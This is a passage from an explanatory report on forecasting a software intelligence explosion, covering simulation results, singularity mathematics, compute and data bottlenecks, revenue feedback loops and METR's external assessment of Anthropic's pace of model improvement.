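With every input at its median, the first doubling of software takes 11 days instead of three months. Doublings get slightly shorter for nearly five months, reaching a minimum of just under nine days. By then r has fallen below 1, and progress starts to slow. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which is 4.4 years' worth of AI progress.

If r had stayed at exactly 1, there would have been 32 doublings in the year. So at the median, nearly all the extra progress comes from the initial jump in research labour rather than from the feedback that follows.

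The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other three at their medians.

| Input changed | First-year progress with the low value | First-year progress with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 years' worth | 6.7 years' worth |
| r | 1 year's worth | 11 years' worth (software reaches its limit) |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 years' worth | 5.2 years' worth |
| p | 4.3 years' worth | 4.5 years' worth |

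The result depends most on r, followed by the initial speed-up. The distance to the limits matters little at the median, because software doesn't get close to them in the first year, but a great deal when r is high. With r at 3.6, software reaches or nearly reaches its limit within the year, so the first year contains 6 to almost 16 years' worth of progress, depending on where the limit is.

The guesses about limits therefore affect one headline probability, the chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year, more than the other, the chance of three years' worth. When Davidson raised the top of the distance range by six orders of magnitude and reran the model, the first probability rose by about ten percentage points and the second hardly changed.

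Before rounding, those chances were 18 and 57 per cent. Davidson and Houlden gave a 41 per cent chance that software would deliver three years' worth of progress within four months, and a 12 per cent chance that it would deliver ten years' worth in the same time. They think progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year and might exceed ten times that pace, but they see no way to reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. By a rough calculation, their model gives a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

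Even a moderate outcome, such as six years' worth of progress, would mean about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Davidson and Houlden suggest that this could turn 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people into 30 million superintelligent AIs that think 120 times as fast as people.

### What the simulation leaves out

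Keeping the stock of chips fixed makes the forecast conservative, since companies would probably keep buying chips. Other assumptions may make it too aggressive. For example, the model assumes that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past, but AI may have to spend a lot of compute producing its own training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the need for data better than any human source would slow the explosion but not stop it.

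The sudden start is also artificial. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI initially speeds up software progress by 10 per cent and the boost then grows over five years. The chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, but they had also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits further away, reasoning that fewer improvements would have been used up when this version began. Davidson has said that a gradual build-up would make takeoff slower if the inputs stayed the same.

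That version seems closer to what is happening. If AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times by November 2026, as the AI Futures Project calculated, then part of the eightfold speed-up is arriving before full automation, and the remaining jump will be smaller.

### Does the paper look more rigorous than it is?

One critic objected that the paper's length and formality were out of proportion to its evidence. One typical estimate was that better learning algorithms could improve on the brain's by 3 to 30 times. The critic asked why the figure couldn't be 300, or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain it. The critic thought many readers would see a 40-page paper with equations and thousands of simulated futures and assume it had real evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion.

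Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper's length comes from approaching each input from several angles. He said writing the model down makes the reasoning easy to inspect and lets others try their own numbers. But he accepted much of the complaint. The estimates of the limits came largely from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and he agreed that the range was probably too narrow. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added a warning at the top that guesswork had significantly influenced the results.

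He disputed the claim that the paper contains no evidence about how big an explosion would be. The paper cites data suggesting that r could already be below 1, in which case an explosion would soon end. It adds that ten years' worth of progress requires an efficiency gain that is enormous by historical standards, and that r might well fall below 1 along the way.

The critic is right about the limits, and the 18 per cent figure has the same weakness. The objection applies less to the 57 per cent figure, but that figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which is estimated mostly from small surveys. Neither number is a measured probability, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes is more useful. Three years' worth of progress in one year requires only a large initial speed-up that doesn't fade quickly, whereas ten years' worth also requires a high r and distant limits.

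### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Davidson and Houlden had to add a limit because, without one, an r above 1 would take software to infinity at a finite date. In August 2026, Ord concluded that this infinity comes partly from the equations modellers usually choose.

In those equations, AI improves at a speed proportional to its current level, A, raised to some power. If that power is even slightly above 1, say 1.001, the curve rises towards a vertical line on the graph (a vertical asymptote). Mathematicians call this a singularity.

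To find out what other kinds of growth are possible, Ord lets the speed of improvement be any function of the current level, f(A). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that level. Adding up those times from the starting level, A₀, all the way to infinity gives:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total time for all of A's doublings is finite, A grows without limit as it approaches a time t*, called a singularity. For example, suppose A starts at 1 and its growth rate f(A) is A². Getting from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, getting from 2 to 4 takes a quarter, and getting from 4 to 8 takes an eighth. All the doublings together, though infinite in number, take one unit of time.

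Now suppose that f(A) is A log A. Growing from 10 to 100 takes as long as growing from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. The number of zeros doubles in each period, so A eventually outpaces any exponential curve, but because the periods don't get shorter, A never reaches infinity. This is called double exponential growth.

Ord describes how such growth could happen. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form because growth doesn't become infinite in a finite time. But it covers only a narrow range of possibilities, and researchers duplicating one another's work could easily push growth out of that range. Ord would have considered it little more than a curiosity if AI systems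 improved continuously.

### Why the length of each round matters

AI systems improve in discrete rounds, and the length of each round is its generation time. Ord writes this as T₁ for the first round, T₂ for the second and so on. If ΔA is the gain from a round, he proves that a singularity happens if and only if:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

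If each round of self-improvement adds a finite amount, the total can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it. In that case, the total will pass every finite level as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next.

Shorter rounds and bigger gains are therefore not interchangeable. Suppose that rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that each round multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the rounds take infinite time in total, so there is no singularity. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a singularity follows even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

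Ord illustrates the point with a model Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It works like Yudkowsky's example, in which AI researchers double computer speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that all the doublings finish within four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory can't make a new chip any faster. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round takes one month. After four years the researchers have finished six rounds, and their computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they have finished 18 rounds, and their computers are about 260,000 times as fast. Growth is still very fast, at twelve doublings a year, but it is now only exponential because the doubling time has stopped shrinking.

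If the gain from each month-long round kept growing, one round might contain two doublings, the next four and the next eight. Doubling times would shrink towards zero without a singularity, so a falling doubling time isn't evidence that one is approaching.

### Training runs as a minimum round

For the largest AI models, training a new system from scratch takes up much of each round of improvement. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson took three months as the typical training time and asked how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion.

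Companies can shorten a training run by using better algorithms to train an equally good model with less compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. Davidson's median estimate was that software would have to double five times for the pace of software progress to double. Halving the training time as well would take a sixth doubling, so the acceleration would take only about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two, a much bigger delay.

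This calculation assumes that training runs have already shortened by the time AI takes over research. Davidson also made a simple spreadsheet model in which they have not. The table shows how many months after full automation software in the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
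|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining would slow progress more after a sudden jump to full automation than after a gradual transition, because a company facing a sudden jump would have had no reason to shorten its training runs beforehand. If training runs initially take 100 days, Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months. It could be faster if AI improved a lot through methods that need no new training run, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run existing models.

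Every case in the table still reaches infinity because the spreadsheet allows retraining to get faster without limit. Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. Some rounds are already very short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

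A minimum time between AI generations would affect Davidson and Houlden's extreme results far more than their median. At the median, software doubles every nine to 17 days throughout the first year. If new models took a month to train, each round would contain two or three doublings, and most of the progress would still come from the initial speed-up. With r at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, the doubling time falls to about 20 minutes, which would require AI to use its own discoveries almost instantly. Davidson and Houlden found almost the same probabilities when they included retraining, but they let training runs shorten as fast as necessary, with no minimum length.

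### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine pace. Eventually improvements run out and progress gradually levels off.

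This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by a constant proportion. If that proportion falls as ideas get harder to find, the machine-speed phase could be short or could slow down from the start. The equations with an r above 1 might still describe the period when rounds are getting shorter well, and Ord considers them useful for it. They would fail once rounds stopped getting shorter, which could happen long before AI approached any limit on its abilities.

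The plateau could also come well below the highest level of intelligence that physics allows. Even an ideal neural network might use the available compute inefficiently, and an AI might lack training data for some skills. A poor starting system could stall the process early. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and forecasters can't assume that either would produce an all-knowing machine.

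### How a fast explosion would look from outside

Ruling out a singularity removes very little of the danger. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. Society would still have to cope with a decade of human-paced progress every year. Most outcomes in Davidson and Houlden's simulation are similar, with a large initial jump followed by modest acceleration or none.

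Forecasters would also find it hard to tell early on what kind of explosion was under way. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. A forecaster using the standard equation might conclude that the measure was heading for a singularity. If its monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times as large after a year, but it would never become infinite.

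An elasticity above 1, measured over a limited period, is weak evidence for the same reason. It shows that growth is accelerating over that period, but later rounds could behave differently. Near the threshold, small measurement errors also lead to completely different long-run forecasts. Ord recommends watching how the elasticity changes and how far generation times could fall. Ord also suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

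## Could compute, data or human work stall the feedback?

Most of these forecasts assume that research keeps responding to extra AI labour in the same way. It would respond less if AI researchers ran short of something they couldn't produce themselves, such as chips for experiments, good training data or the judgement of experienced people. Cunningham and colleagues treat each shortage as a falling elasticity, so the feedback could speed up for a while and then stall.

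### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs both ideas and chips to test them on. If the stock of chips is fixed, how far the feedback can go depends largely on whether extra labour can replace experiments. Labour and compute are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when researchers with more time design one careful experiment instead of ten careless ones. They are complements if more of one helps little without more of the other, as when nobody can trust an idea until it has passed a test that uses a lot of compute.

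Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another, and Tadepalli applied it to research tasks. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. In the standard formula, research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, research effort roughly doubles, and even infinite labour could not more than double it.

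Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition, an r above 1, is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because fixed compute holds back part of the research. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a human workforce of constant size could then have caused an explosion without AI.

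The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, uses data on staff, wages, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The companies did, and the estimated σ of 2.58 implies that the two inputs are strong substitutes.

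Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, replacing total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning experiments on the scale of a company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

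| Data used | σ for labour and total research compute | σ for labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. But a different method of pricing compute lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, which weakens the evidence for substitutes.

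The second column has a more basic problem, because the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the method depends on data about how that number changed. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives a much higher ratio of research to training compute, with about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

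The study therefore leaves the question open, but it shows that the answer depends on how large the experiments need to be. Compute may not be much of an obstacle if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but a software intelligence explosion looks very unlikely if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that AI might find better ways of doing so.

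Even if labour and compute are complements, AI could still speed up software progress a lot if the ceiling were high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Davidson, considers an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That limit is well above the eightfold initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. A commenter on LessWrong objected that even 0.83 was too pessimistic, because the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude and neither has yet become a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive, but less so if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments.

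Even the middle case, with σ equal to 1, changes the forecast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three areas of AI software, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill also estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI. If σ is 1 and compute is fixed, only the remaining third responds to AI labour. That divides r by three, to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows down instead.

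Time, as well as compute, may limit the feedback. In Jones's equation, adding researchers always helps, so a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries must come in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. Whether growth explodes then depends partly on how quickly better technology raises that ceiling.

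### How could anyone settle it?

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. A company could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare how many useful algorithms each group finds. It could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It could also vary algorithms and training data separately to see how much each contributes.

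The largest of these tests would require a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as randomising the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, that would suggest that staff and compute are complements.

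A LessWrong post, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, argues that forecasters may not learn much from such experiments yet. If AI still can't do some essential part of research, adding more AI will bring diminishing returns, even if AI that could do every part would cause an explosion. The post still favors building the facilities for these experiments, because they would be most informative when researchers had the least time to design them.

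### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A company also needs chips to train its finished models, and some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had each made it less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested produced only a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch from the LSTM, an older neural network design, to the Transformer that underlies today's language models.

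The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could explain. In very small training runs, the total gain over the decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

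Much of what looked like steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from two ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. That source of progress would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit from better algorithms. If the company then doubles T to 200, and A is already at least 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, because the larger run can benefit from algorithms that added nothing before.

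Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off, and the evidence for scale-dependence also has limits. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They are sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, which few researchers have studied. The analysis stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since then.

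Future progress might also depend less on scale if researchers neglected small training runs only because budgets were growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that academic laboratories, which have few chips, already put some effort into finding algorithms suited to small runs. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have the same incentive. A company could also move chips from experiments to final training runs. If those runs used only a tenth of its research compute, it could make them up to ten times larger, but it could do this only once and would have to stop experimenting to get the full increase.

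Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the finding could make an explosion either less or more likely. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months with fixed compute, instead of every seven. If that pattern continues, progress on a fixed stock of chips will be slower than most forecasts assume. But larger training runs may make new groups of algorithms useful. An explosion that began when companies could train with 10^32 operations might have many more improvements available than one that began at 10^27. Nobody has evidence about what those algorithms would be.

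Scale-dependence could also make good algorithms harder to recognise. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. AI researchers with too few chips might therefore discard the most helpful ideas because those ideas look unimpressive in small tests.

### Why progress might come in spurts

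AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses one unit of compute. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Another tenfold improvement in the first process reduces the total to 1.01 units, which raises the overall gain to only about 1.98. The overall gain will stay below a factor of two unless the second process also improves.

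Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress may even meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while the easier process makes up most of the cost, then stop meeting it as the other process becomes the larger cost. Some components also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. A forecaster who extrapolated from the middle of a spurt would badly overestimate later progress.

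Cunningham and the computer scientist Manish Shetty developed a related "apple-picking" model of AI research in 2026. AI agents quickly and cheaply pick the apples they can reach, then make little further progress. Human researchers are slower but can reach higher branches. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* says that one agent can be as good as one human, "but two agents are not as good as two humans". A company should therefore spend first on agents and then on people, until a better AI model lets the agents reach a little higher.

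Evidence from the first half of 2026 fits this picture well. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two improvements made with AI help saved about 1 per cent each, while a training method invented by people had saved 21 per cent.

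METR used the same contest to compare what extra spending on agents and on people achieves. It estimates that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. If agents soon run out of improvements they can find, running twice as many of them adds little, which is a problem for models in which better algorithms speed up research mainly by letting the same chips run more AI researchers.

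But the improvements within reach change with each generation of models, so these results are weak evidence about the limits of later ones. Even if each generation brings only a one-off gain, overall progress can look smooth when companies release new models every few months. Human discoveries also give agents new things to optimise. The feedback would stall only if the gains from each generation became too small to produce a model that is better at finding improvements.

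### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Some of the gains credited to algorithms may have come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data had far more effect than most of the well-known changes to how models work, and that few recent algorithms have had a massive impact. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but adds that even this depends on having the right data.

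An experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports him, at least for small models. The experimenters combined training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, then tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

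The ratio could be quite different for the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments miss much of the benefit of better methods. Small experiments may also exaggerate the benefit of better data, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor data, while a large one can learn something from almost any data. The write-up includes this caveat and adds that many better methods mattered because they made larger training runs possible.

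If data drove much of the progress, the feedback could weaken as the supply runs out. Most of the newer datasets in the experiment were better selections from the same archive of the web, and filtering a fixed collection can yield only limited gains. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

AI can do the research needed to produce good data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that many past improvements came from trying different datasets and seeing which produced the best model, and automated researchers could do that too, though they would still need compute for the tests. AI can also write its own exercises in mathematics or programming and keep the ones whose answers it can check. A lack of data is therefore less likely to stall AI research than work where feedback is slow or costly, such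 as biology.

Some of the knowledge needed may never have been written down. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the skill of running experiments, managing large computing clusters and making chips is in people's heads. He thinks collecting enough data to begin would take months, even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, and that the first attempt to use the data would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre says his company, which builds practice environments for training AI, already struggles to find enough experts to design them.

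Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than AI does (a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours), so much better learning methods must be possible, and an automated research workforce would look for them. He also expects companies to buy whatever data they need, since they already spend billions of dollars a year on it. He argues convincingly that AI could eventually overcome the shortage, but Reed's objection is about how long that would take. A delay of several years would rule out a takeoff lasting months, even though it would not stop the feedback.

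### Lambert's friction and Naam's missing strength

In his Interconnects essay on lossy self-improvement, Nathan Lambert expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because good research involves more than improving a single measure. He accepts that agents will be very good at that, for example at making a model predict text more accurately. But he argues that a model with a better score isn't always more useful, and that the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

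He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. This is a good reason to expect ideas to get harder to find, but β already represents that in Jones's equation. Allen's argument doesn't show that the difficulty will grow faster than the AI workforce.

Lambert's point about judgement is stronger, because no simple benchmark tests it. The best reply is that AI's research judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. But choosing the next step is only part of what Lambert describes, and the comparison doesn't show that AI can run a whole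 research programme.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but argues that each advance takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace.

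Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation gives a smaller shortfall. They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. If the fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff is accurate, and AI gave no uplift in February 2025, each point since then has added about 9 per cent, and the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two. But uplift applies only to labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, each point adds only about 3 per cent, and the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of about five, at the lower end of Naam's range.

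So Naam's estimate is defensible as an average for that period. It is weaker as a forecast, because the effect of each ECI point seems to be growing as AI takes over more of the work. He also wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration in September, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

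### Could revenue buy a way out?

All these limits are tightest when the supply of chips and data is fixed, but better AI earns money that companies spend on more of both. Davidson and Houlden modelled such feedback loops with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek in an April 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They showed how several loops, each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, can sustain one together.

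Their method tracks how growth in each stock, such as algorithms, chips or data, speeds up the growth of the others. They put these effects in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself. Growth accelerates if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI and reduce it to a sum:

research loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

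The first loop is the research loop described so far. In the second, more capable AI raises revenue, which pays for training compute and data that make the next AI more capable. In the third, revenue pays for chips for running experiments and AI researchers. With invented values of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.2, each loop is below 1 and could not sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because they total 1.05.

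The extra chips would ease several bottlenecks at once by allowing more experiments and the larger training runs that some algorithms need. In the extreme case above, where algorithmic progress was useless if training compute (T) stayed fixed, each doubling of training compute would quadruple capability for as long as algorithms stayed ahead of it. The chip loop could add to the supply of chips, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip design and chip manufacture as separate loops. Chan and colleagues report that in the model by Davidson and his co-authors, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

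The sum assumes that one per cent more revenue buys one per cent more of each input. This is reasonable for one company too small to affect the price of chips, but less so for a whole industry competing for the same factories and electricity. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as AI revenue. Halperin argues that if productivity doesn't rise fast enough, the size of the economy will eventually limit investment in AI.

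Construction can also fail for reasons that money doesn't fix. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Even projects that go ahead take far longer than a software update, so spending revenue on data centres could keep the feedback going over several years but would do little for an explosion within months.

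## How strong is the feedback inside AI companies now?

The feedback often runs through models that nobody outside the AI companies has used. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest look an outside group has had at it. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. How reliable that estimate is depends on what METR saw and how it measured the pace.

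### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

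METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access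 to companies. It also disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are the biggest loss for modelling the feedback, because r depends on them. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

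The full text might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

### Is the pace really twice as fast?

The evidence that METR could publish rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates AECI scores from internal and external benchmarks, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR compared the scores' growth rate after October 2025 with their growth rate since March 2024. The table gives the results as Bot Mutiny reports them.

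| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using the redacted evidence too | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumed distribution of difficulty among benchmark tasks, which determines how much credit a model gets for solving the hardest remaining questions. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10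 per cent.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison between companies.

A forecaster who looked only at public models could also explain the data with a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to bring at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked at the time whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Mowshowitz argues that scores for Anthropic's internal models rule out the single jump. Adding the most recent scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal scores make a lasting change more likely, but Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before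 late 2025, which makes the later growth look more impressive.

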